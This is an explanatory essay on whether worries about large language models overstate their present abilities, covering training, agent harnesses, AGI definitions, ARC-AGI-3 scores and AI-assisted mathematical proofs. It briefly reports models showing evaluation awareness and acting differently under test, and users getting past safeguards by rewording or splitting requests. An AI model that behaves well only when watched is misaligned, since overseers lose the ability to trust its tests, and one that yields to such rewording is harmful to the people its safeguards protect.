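# Do Concerns About Large Language Models Overstate What They Can Do Now?

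## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. At least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week by late 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. Many people worry that these systems will help criminals break into computers or help amateurs make weapons, and that some later version will act outside anyone's control.

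Some critics answer that people who raise this alarm credit language models with abilities they lack. These critics think the serious prospect is general AI (often called AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. They argue that it may come much later or from another kind of system, and that work on making today's models safe would do more good elsewhere.

That answer combines three claims. The claim about ability is that current language models can do less than the worry about them assumes. The claim about danger is that the gravest harm would come from general AI, not from these models. The claim about priority is that safety work on present systems (evaluating, training, monitoring and securing them) therefore deserves less effort. The main difficulty is the inference marked by "therefore", because each claim can be true while another is false.

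Suppose a company gives a mediocre AI system the password to its customer database and the right to delete records. The system misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong ones. This accident requires access but very little ability. If the same system controlled a power grid, it could cause grave harm without being any more capable. Critics would then be right that the system has limited ability but wrong that it poses little danger. Bengio and colleagues add that when systems act on their own, people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage. Misuse doesn't require great ability either. Criminals already use AI systems for scams and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues call such harm well documented, though they find little systematic data on how common or severe it is.

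A strong system can also be fairly safe. A chess program that beats every human player threatens nobody, since it can only output chess moves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a closer case, in which two products share one underlying model. Fable carries strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone may use it. Organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. Both have the same ability, but Fable's safeguards are meant to limit what a stranger can do with it. This works only if the safeguards hold, and Bengio and colleagues found that users could still sometimes get harmful output by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps. Still, the example shows how today's models might be far stronger than the critics suppose while general AI might remain the greater threat.

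The same survey gives the critics some support on danger. Using evidence from before December 2025, it concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. But someone who agrees with the critics about both ability and danger can still disagree with them about priority. If methods developed on weak systems carry over to strong ones, weak systems are a good place to develop them. Conversely, someone who thinks present models are strong and dangerous could still want to spend the next dollar elsewhere, if safety work on those models already had plenty of money or did not work.

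### How developers train a language model

Training starts with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). The network takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another) to lower the penalty.

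Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network develops whatever internal patterns help it predict the text, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or chemistry. For example, patterns from chemistry help it predict a chemistry textbook.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training text. So developers train it further, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In one version, the scores come from people's preferences between answers.

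In another version, an automatic check produces the scores. The model attempts a programming problem several times, software tests each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Training on mathematics problems with known answers works the same way. No person has to read the attempts, so a developer can run the process on an enormous scale.

Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until it is ground, and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that did not write out steps answered "sugar cube" and justified it line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose the coffee bean. Longer chains use more computing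 power and tend to give better results on hard mathematics and science. A model's ability therefore depends partly on how much computing power someone is willing to pay for when using it.

This way of training gives a reason to expect uneven abilities. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but an experienced lawyer may take a week to judge whether a legal strategy is wise, and another lawyer may still disagree. Most of the evidence that reasoning techniques help comes from mathematics and programming. Experts disagree about how far the gains will extend to other fields, and this accounts for much of the dispute over what language models can do.

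### How a harness turns a model into an agent

A language model on its own only outputs text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it acts over many steps instead of answering once. The software that makes this possible is the harness, which some writers call scaffolding.

The harness first sends the model a goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs text that may contain a command, such as one to open a file or run a test. The harness carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or money. On a long task, the record can become too long for the model to take in at once, so the harness has to shorten it or store parts of it elsewhere.

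An agent's ability therefore depends on both its model and its harness. AI systems have helped to design new proteins and find faster algorithms, and Bengio and colleagues remark that such advances often come less from the newest model's raw power than from how well people combined it with other components. The harness also determines what the model is permitted to do. The same model may be limited to chatting in one harness and able to pay invoices in another, so judging its ability does not settle how dangerous it is.

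Long loops can fail because an early mistake stays in the record and later steps build on it. In the studies the survey drew on, agents often lost track of their progress as tasks grew longer, and a single pop-up advertisement could derail a whole task.

### What counts as general AI

There is no agreed definition of artificial general intelligence, and the common ones measure different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures performance at paid work and requires independence as well as skill. Under a broader definition, a system must match or surpass people across most or all cognitive tasks, including many that nobody pays for. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for performance across a range of tasks, with five levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso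 and superhuman. A competent general AI does better than half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and a superhuman one does better than all of them. The researchers placed the ChatGPT of that time at the lowest level, on a par with an unskilled person.

A hypothetical system might draft contracts, keep accounts, write software and analyse data, each better than six in ten of the people who do that work for a living. But it cannot operate a robot, it miscounts the objects in a photograph, and a manager has to set its tasks every morning and check the results at night. This system is a competent general AI on the DeepMind scale if those trades and others like them make a wide enough range. It fails OpenAI's test because it is not highly autonomous and because much paid work is physical. It might meet the cognitive definition if that requires "most" tasks, but it would certainly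 fail if the definition requires "all" of them.

So a claim that general AI has arrived, or is decades off, means little until the speaker picks a definition. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported one such claim in September. A high score on a puzzle test meant to measure general intelligence also means little without a definition. The label may matter less than it seems for judging danger, because a system could meet none of these definitions and still be very good at breaking into computers.

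### Why a test can overstate or understate ability

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the usual score is a success rate, the share of tasks or attempts that succeed. These rates are easy to misread. If attempts are independent, a system that succeeds 80% of the time will get ten tasks in a row right only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). Whether 80% is enough depends on the consequences of failure. A hospital could not accept one error in five, but a burglar who can try every door on a street could accept a success rate far below 80%.

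Test scores can overstate a model's ability for several reasons. The best known is contamination, which occurs when the training data includes benchmark questions or answers, so that a high score partly reflects memory. According to Bengio and colleagues, most developers neither track nor disclose it. They also cite work in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell significantly when the problems contained irrelevant information. In another study they cite, an agent's code ran correctly but needed a lot of human work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Testers sometimes make mistakes too. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed a setup error that had started two OpenAI models further inside a simulated company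 network than the institute intended.

Tests can also miss abilities that a model has. Models once seemed poor at adding large numbers, but they did much better when researchers prompted them to work step by step. Their earlier poor results were partly due to how testers had worded the question. A weak harness, too little computing power, or a safeguard that makes the model refuse can also hide an ability.

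A newer difficulty is evaluation awareness. Models can increasingly tell a test from real use, and they may behave differently in the two. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, where the company concedes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. This awareness makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in real use, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

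If a system succeeds at a test, it can do the task at least under the test's conditions, though perhaps not in the messier conditions of an ordinary workplace. If it fails, another attempt with a different prompt or harness might still succeed. Bengio and colleagues accept that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do some dangerous thing. The critics' claim about ability is largely of that kind, so they have the harder burden of proof. The people who worry have a burden too, since they often draw conclusions about the real world from test results.

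The survey calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" and the distance between test results and practical use an "evaluation gap". In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad under competition-like conditions, while leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

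The general pattern is better evidence than any single item on the survey's list of failures. That list included mathematics and science problems that require novel insight. In November 2026, Anthropic said its newest models had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The claim deserves some caution because Anthropic was describing its own product, but any statement about what models cannot do should include a date.

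### The models and the camps in December 2026

OpenAI's most capable public model is GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and the cheaper Sol for everyday work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for both models, is dated 17 November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and also offers Claude Opus 5.5. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Kavukcuoglu's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) describes it as frontier-level at a lower cost. Google says Neon equals or beats its own Gemini 4 Carbon at a 60% lower price, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*.

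Which model is best depends on the use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models in his newsletter thezvi, found GPT-6.2 Astra intelligent but in many ways less useful than earlier models, and he kept working mostly with Opus 5.5.

People who argue about large language models fall roughly into four camps. Sceptics think the models' successes are narrow and that tests overstate their abilities. Others are impressed by the models but expect general AI to come from a different kind of system, so the lessons of language models may not apply to it. A third group thinks language models are the most likely route to general AI, and so sees safety work on them as early work on making general AI safe. A fourth group cares little about when or whether general AI arrives, because they think current models can already do enough harm to need attention.

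## The ARC-AGI puzzles and the claim that general intelligence has arrived

OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" in September 2026 rested largely on one score, the 99.9% that its model GPT-6 Astra achieved on a set of small puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. The designers wanted the games to measure how well a system copes with something it has never seen. Many critics think language models cannot cope with unfamiliar problems, so the score is directly relevant to their claim.

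### Intelligence as efficiency

The idea behind the games comes from François Chollet, an AI researcher who argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence. With enough training data, a developer can train a system to do almost any single task well. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Suppose two people learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, but one needed ten hands and the other ten thousand. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the faster learner would score far higher on Chollet's measure.

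Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation defines general AI as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions cover what a system can do but not how it learned to do it. A system that had practiced every human job for the equivalent of a million years could meet those two definitions without meeting the foundation's.

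Because stored knowledge would spoil this kind of measurement, the puzzles draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The puzzles contain no words or numerals and don't rely on conventions such as green for "go".

### How the puzzles work

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) use coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the left-hand grid into the right-hand one, and applies it to a new grid.

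Here is an invented example, easier than most. In one pair, the left-hand grid has a red bar three cells long above a blue bar five cells long, and the right-hand grid has only the blue bar. The rule could be "keep the blue bar", "keep the lower bar" or "keep the longer bar". In another pair, a green bar of four cells lies above a blue bar of two, and only the green bar remains. This eliminates colour and position and leaves length. Given a new grid with bars of three, six and four cells, the solver should keep the bar of six. Two examples are far too few for statistical learning, and every puzzle has its own rule. People spend about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2, where several rules interact.

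ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs with games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each environment has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 began an environment labelled ar25. A blue shape moved three columns left while an orange shape moved three columns right. By the fifth frame, the model had inferred that the shapes were mirror images about a line near column 31. If that line ran exactly along column 31, moving a blue piece from column 20 to column 17 would move its orange twin from column 42 to column 45. A player who understands this can predict the effect of later moves without trying them, but still has to discover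 which arrangement wins the level. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.8 succeeded on early levels and then committed to a wrong intermediate goal.

The scoring favors models that finish levels in few actions. For each level, the scoring program divides the number of actions a typical successful human tester needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If the human needed 20 actions and the model needed 40, the level earns 25%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so there is no penalty for long reasoning between them. Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human tester on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 10% for the game (0.25 × 6/15).

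So a model with a low score may still have had a good deal of partial success. A model that finished three games in ten at half the human efficiency would score only 7.5%. The formula therefore doesn't support Alberto's conclusion, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that a model that scored 7.8% solved fewer than one game in ten.

When ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments, it means that at least two of roughly ten testers finished each one, not that every tester did. In the results from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, 5 of the 14 people who tried the environment wa30 completed all its levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

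### How fast the scores rose

These scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps out of public view, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores come from its own standard set-up.

| Date | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
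| June 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

AI systems went from solving almost none of ARC-AGI-2 to solving nearly all of it in fourteen months. In the test's public competition, the best team scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). That team used a small model that it trained on synthetic puzzles. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers.

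Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style and solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning behind them. After training on millions of such puzzles, a model would find few test puzzles new. The foundation believes something like this happened with both grid tests, perhaps by accident. Its evidence includes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the numbers in the grid to the correct ARC colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the test nor the colours.

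For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 environments and held back 110 that were harder and deliberately different. Models scored very low at first. The news site The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% at a cost of around $10,000. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had over 90% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so its skill at one kind of new puzzle had carried over poorly to another.

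Within the month, Claude Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol. ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the format of the games became public, could have trained it on similar ones. The article cites Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on the genre, though his results cannot establish what data Anthropic used.

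Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for years that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and badly on problems further from it. The Witness results give his argument some support, but they cover one model on one private test, and we can't infer from them how Astra would do on that test.

### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published 62.7% and 99.9% for Astra on the same day, for the same hidden games. The harness made most of the difference.

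The dispute over harnesses had begun in July, when OpenAI complained about Sol's low score. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning (its chain of thought). It kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out much of the game again each turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

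OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, summarises a long record where the official harness would cut it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. The higher score can't be fairly compared with Opus 5's 30.2%, because Opus 5 was tested on the harder private games, where Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness.

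Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

In September, ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same bare interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds retained reasoning and compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works out before acting. The standard scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the adapter scores from 96.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI advertised the best adapter score, but this hardly matters because the adapter scores are so close together. On games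 that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took little more than a quarter of the time.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the ability more to the whole system than to the model, arguing that OpenAI sells a model while an assembled product earned the 99.9%. The argument has some merit, but the adapter supplied only memory. It contained nothing about the games, so the model must have worked out their rules itself. TNW also concedes that any developer can switch on the same features.

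Other harnesses contain a strategy. Researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one environment but left it at 0% on another. Most of that improvement came from the researchers, who had found a method that suited some games and not others. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, but it used the public games, and the foundation has shown that a program replaying recorded human moves also scores 100% on those.

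The adapter seems the fairer set-up for comparing Astra with people, because the people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another, and Astra's 62.7% under it shows a real weakness. Astra could keep any notes it liked under that harness, and a person with a poor memory but a good notebook would probably see a smaller drop in score. ARC Prize believes a future general AI should be able to cope with those conditions. The stronger system matters more for judging danger, since an attacker would use whichever harness worked best.

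TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

### Whether Astra is general AI

OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that it had reached the top of the scale, leaving no room to measure further progress. The company's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, describing Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human tester on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

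That result surprised the foundation's staff, who had thought that even a successful AI would need far more exploration than a person. They found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Astra wrote down what it had learned about a game in its own dense shorthand. In one note, it wrote that it was turn 5 and that the player was at a certain position, empty-handed and facing west.

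In another experiment, a harness called PRO-LONG let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The foundation treats this as the joint work of a model and its tools, because its human testers had no computer to program.

Even so, ARC Prize declined to call Astra general AI. When it launched the test, it warned that a top score would not prove general intelligence, and Knoop wrote after the result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike running a business, where a mistake may not be noticed for months. The foundation's definition also requires a system to acquire *any* human skill efficiently, while ARC-AGI-3 tests one family of skills in one format.

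Other tests of Astra support the same caution. TNW reports that at launch Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. That was the same score as its predecessor's and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra was better than its predecessor at long knowledge tasks but worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. A model can thus get far better at learning new games while its average ability across other work barely changes.

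Scores on puzzle games are also weak evidence of how well a model does paid work, the standard in OpenAI's charter. In a late October report on Astra's two scores, EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had given no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of professional tasks.

The critics' claim about ability still has to change. In March 2026 they could say that no leading language model scored even 1% on simple games that ordinary people learn in minutes. By September this was no longer true under either harness. Anyone who says that language models only repeat what they have seen now has to explain how Astra worked out hidden rules in games that were not public. Training on similar games might explain part of it. A critic could still hold that models learn less well as problems become less like their training. That view fits the Witness results, and ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle it.

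### Attempts to score generality directly

A single test of novelty covers too little to measure general intelligence, so some researchers have tried to measure many abilities at once. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, including Marcus, defines general AI as a system that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human intelligence test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum score of 100.

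GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge and 7 for reasoning about new problems. It scored 0 for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience after training.

The total depends on weighting every ability equally, a choice with no deep justification. It can also hide a crippling gap. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90, yet it would remember nothing from the previous day's work. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognise this problem and use the phrase "capability contortions" for ways of covering up a weakness with a strength, such as using a very long record of a conversation in place of real memory. The adapter that lifted Astra to 99.9% does something similar. It keeps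 what the model has learned available throughout a long game, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so the model doesn't gain a lasting skill.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks think such demands are too high. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, seven months before Astra, they argued that AI already had human-level general intelligence. They pointed out that nobody is good at everything, and that we still consider people intelligent when they make mistakes or lack some abilities. They also rejected the demand that a machine should learn as efficiently as a human.

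They disagree with Chollet here, and no further score can settle the disagreement. If general intelligence means having a wide range of abilities, it doesn't matter how much text a model needed to acquire them. If it means being able to learn new abilities from little data, a wide range is weak evidence of it, because developers may have trained the model for each ability separately. An employer with a fixed list of tasks might reasonably care only about range. But someone who wants to know what a model could do in a situation its developers never prepared it for needs to know how well it learns.

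## Language models on open problems in mathematics

Open problems in mathematics are the hardest test so far of the view that language models only recombine text they have seen. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data, so contamination can't explain a correct proof.

Most mathematics benchmarks use problems with known answers, not open problems. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is one of the hardest. On Tier 4, its most difficult level, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a version in which Epoch had corrected faulty problems. The two scores are only roughly comparable, but the corrections could hardly explain such a large rise.

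Epoch also has a FrontierMath set containing 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems. The official run, which had a fixed budget for each problem, solved 2 of them. All attempts together solved 5 and cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. This set is useful because it records the failures. When a company announces a proof, outsiders seldom learn how many other problems the same system failed to solve.

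### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

Some recent AI proofs are too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians check them with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the kernel at Lean's core as a small section of code that tests for gaps in the logic, starting from basic axioms.

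Slides by de Moura, Lean's chief architect, use the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd as an example. A number *n* is odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some whole number *k*. Squaring *n* gives 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1, which equals 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so the square is odd. In Lean, the author supplies the number 2*k*² + 2*k* and a justification for the algebra, and the kernel checks both. If the author had supplied 2*k*² + *k* instead, the kernel would have rejected the proof, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

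But if the author mistypes the definition and calls *n* odd when *n* = 2*k*, the kernel will still accept a proof that the square of an "odd" number is "odd", and the theorem will be about even numbers. Something similar happened in June 2026 with an advertised Lean proof that P = NP, a famous statement about which problems computers can solve quickly. PostQuantum reports that the project had defined its main statement as "True", so proving it took no work.

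noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes two other ways to cheat. An author can leave in the word "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unproved step through, or add an axiom that assumes what the proof should establish. Software can find both, but only a person can judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended and whether the result matters.

### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

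A run of prominent results began in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which had stood for decades. Several independent mathematicians confirmed the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, for example if its speed at some point grows without limit. OpenAI's agents resolved a version in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, notes that OpenAI wrote out the full result in Lean.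 The work cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

People had done much of the groundwork. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent years working out how an outside force could make a flow break down. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University built on that work and published breakdown results for related fluid equations on the same day that OpenAI published its result. On 20 November they announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports.

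On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Mehta puts the number at 719 in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so it would be wrong to count them all as solved problems.

### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 below 100, but only 78,498 below a million. A formula based on logarithms predicts about 78,630 for the second figure, an error of roughly 130. The Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is equivalent to the claim that the error for primes up to *X* never grows much faster than √*X*.

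The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which extends the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … to complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he said proved the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that he used an unreleased version of the model.

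The next day the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which describes four checks:

- **The statement.** The code proves the version of the hypothesis that Mathlib already contained, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- **The build.** Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
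- **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- **The logic.** Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the exported proof.

The first check addresses the weakness that made the P = NP claim fail. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported the formal statement long before there was a proof it could have been tailored to. A list of open problems from the American Institute of Mathematics contains the same statement, with the placeholder "sorry" instead of a proof. As for the logic, two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

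Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran separate checks and published a log. Unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the five main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function, but not for all the functions mathematicians would like it to cover.

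The proof could now be wrong only if independently written checkers all missed the same false step, which is very unlikely. But no mathematician has yet read and understood the whole argument. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who also said that no human understands it yet, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The Clay Institute's rules for its prize require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president said in early December that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize.

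Alpöge admitted on 23 November that the figure of 250,000 pages for a written version, which appeared in many news reports, was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines. Claude wrote all the code, with direction and suggestions from people, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished running checks on this shorter version on 26 November and found no errors. He is also writing an explanation for human readers, with help from several AI systems. His 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

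### What Alpöge contributed and what Claude contributed

The main account of who did what is a note by Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. He published it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. But his account is detailed, and in it he describes doing a substantial part of the work himself.

The proof is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial for which every solution is a zero repeated many times. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated 20 times, there can be at most 50 solutions. Mathematicians usually use calculus to show that a zero repeats, but calculus has no direct counterpart for whole numbers.

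Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a toy version of the problem. This led to using a chain of transformations called theta lifts as a substitute for repeated zeros. Claude proposed the length of the chain, about √*X* steps for primes up to *X*. thezvi quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that there were tens of such moments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge concedes in a footnote that he isn't yet expert in Claude's parts and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

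Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Few people could have guided Claude as Alpöge did. He has a doctorate from Princeton and had wanted to prove the hypothesis since his youth. The proof is therefore poor evidence of what Claude would do for an ordinary user, or with no one to guide it.

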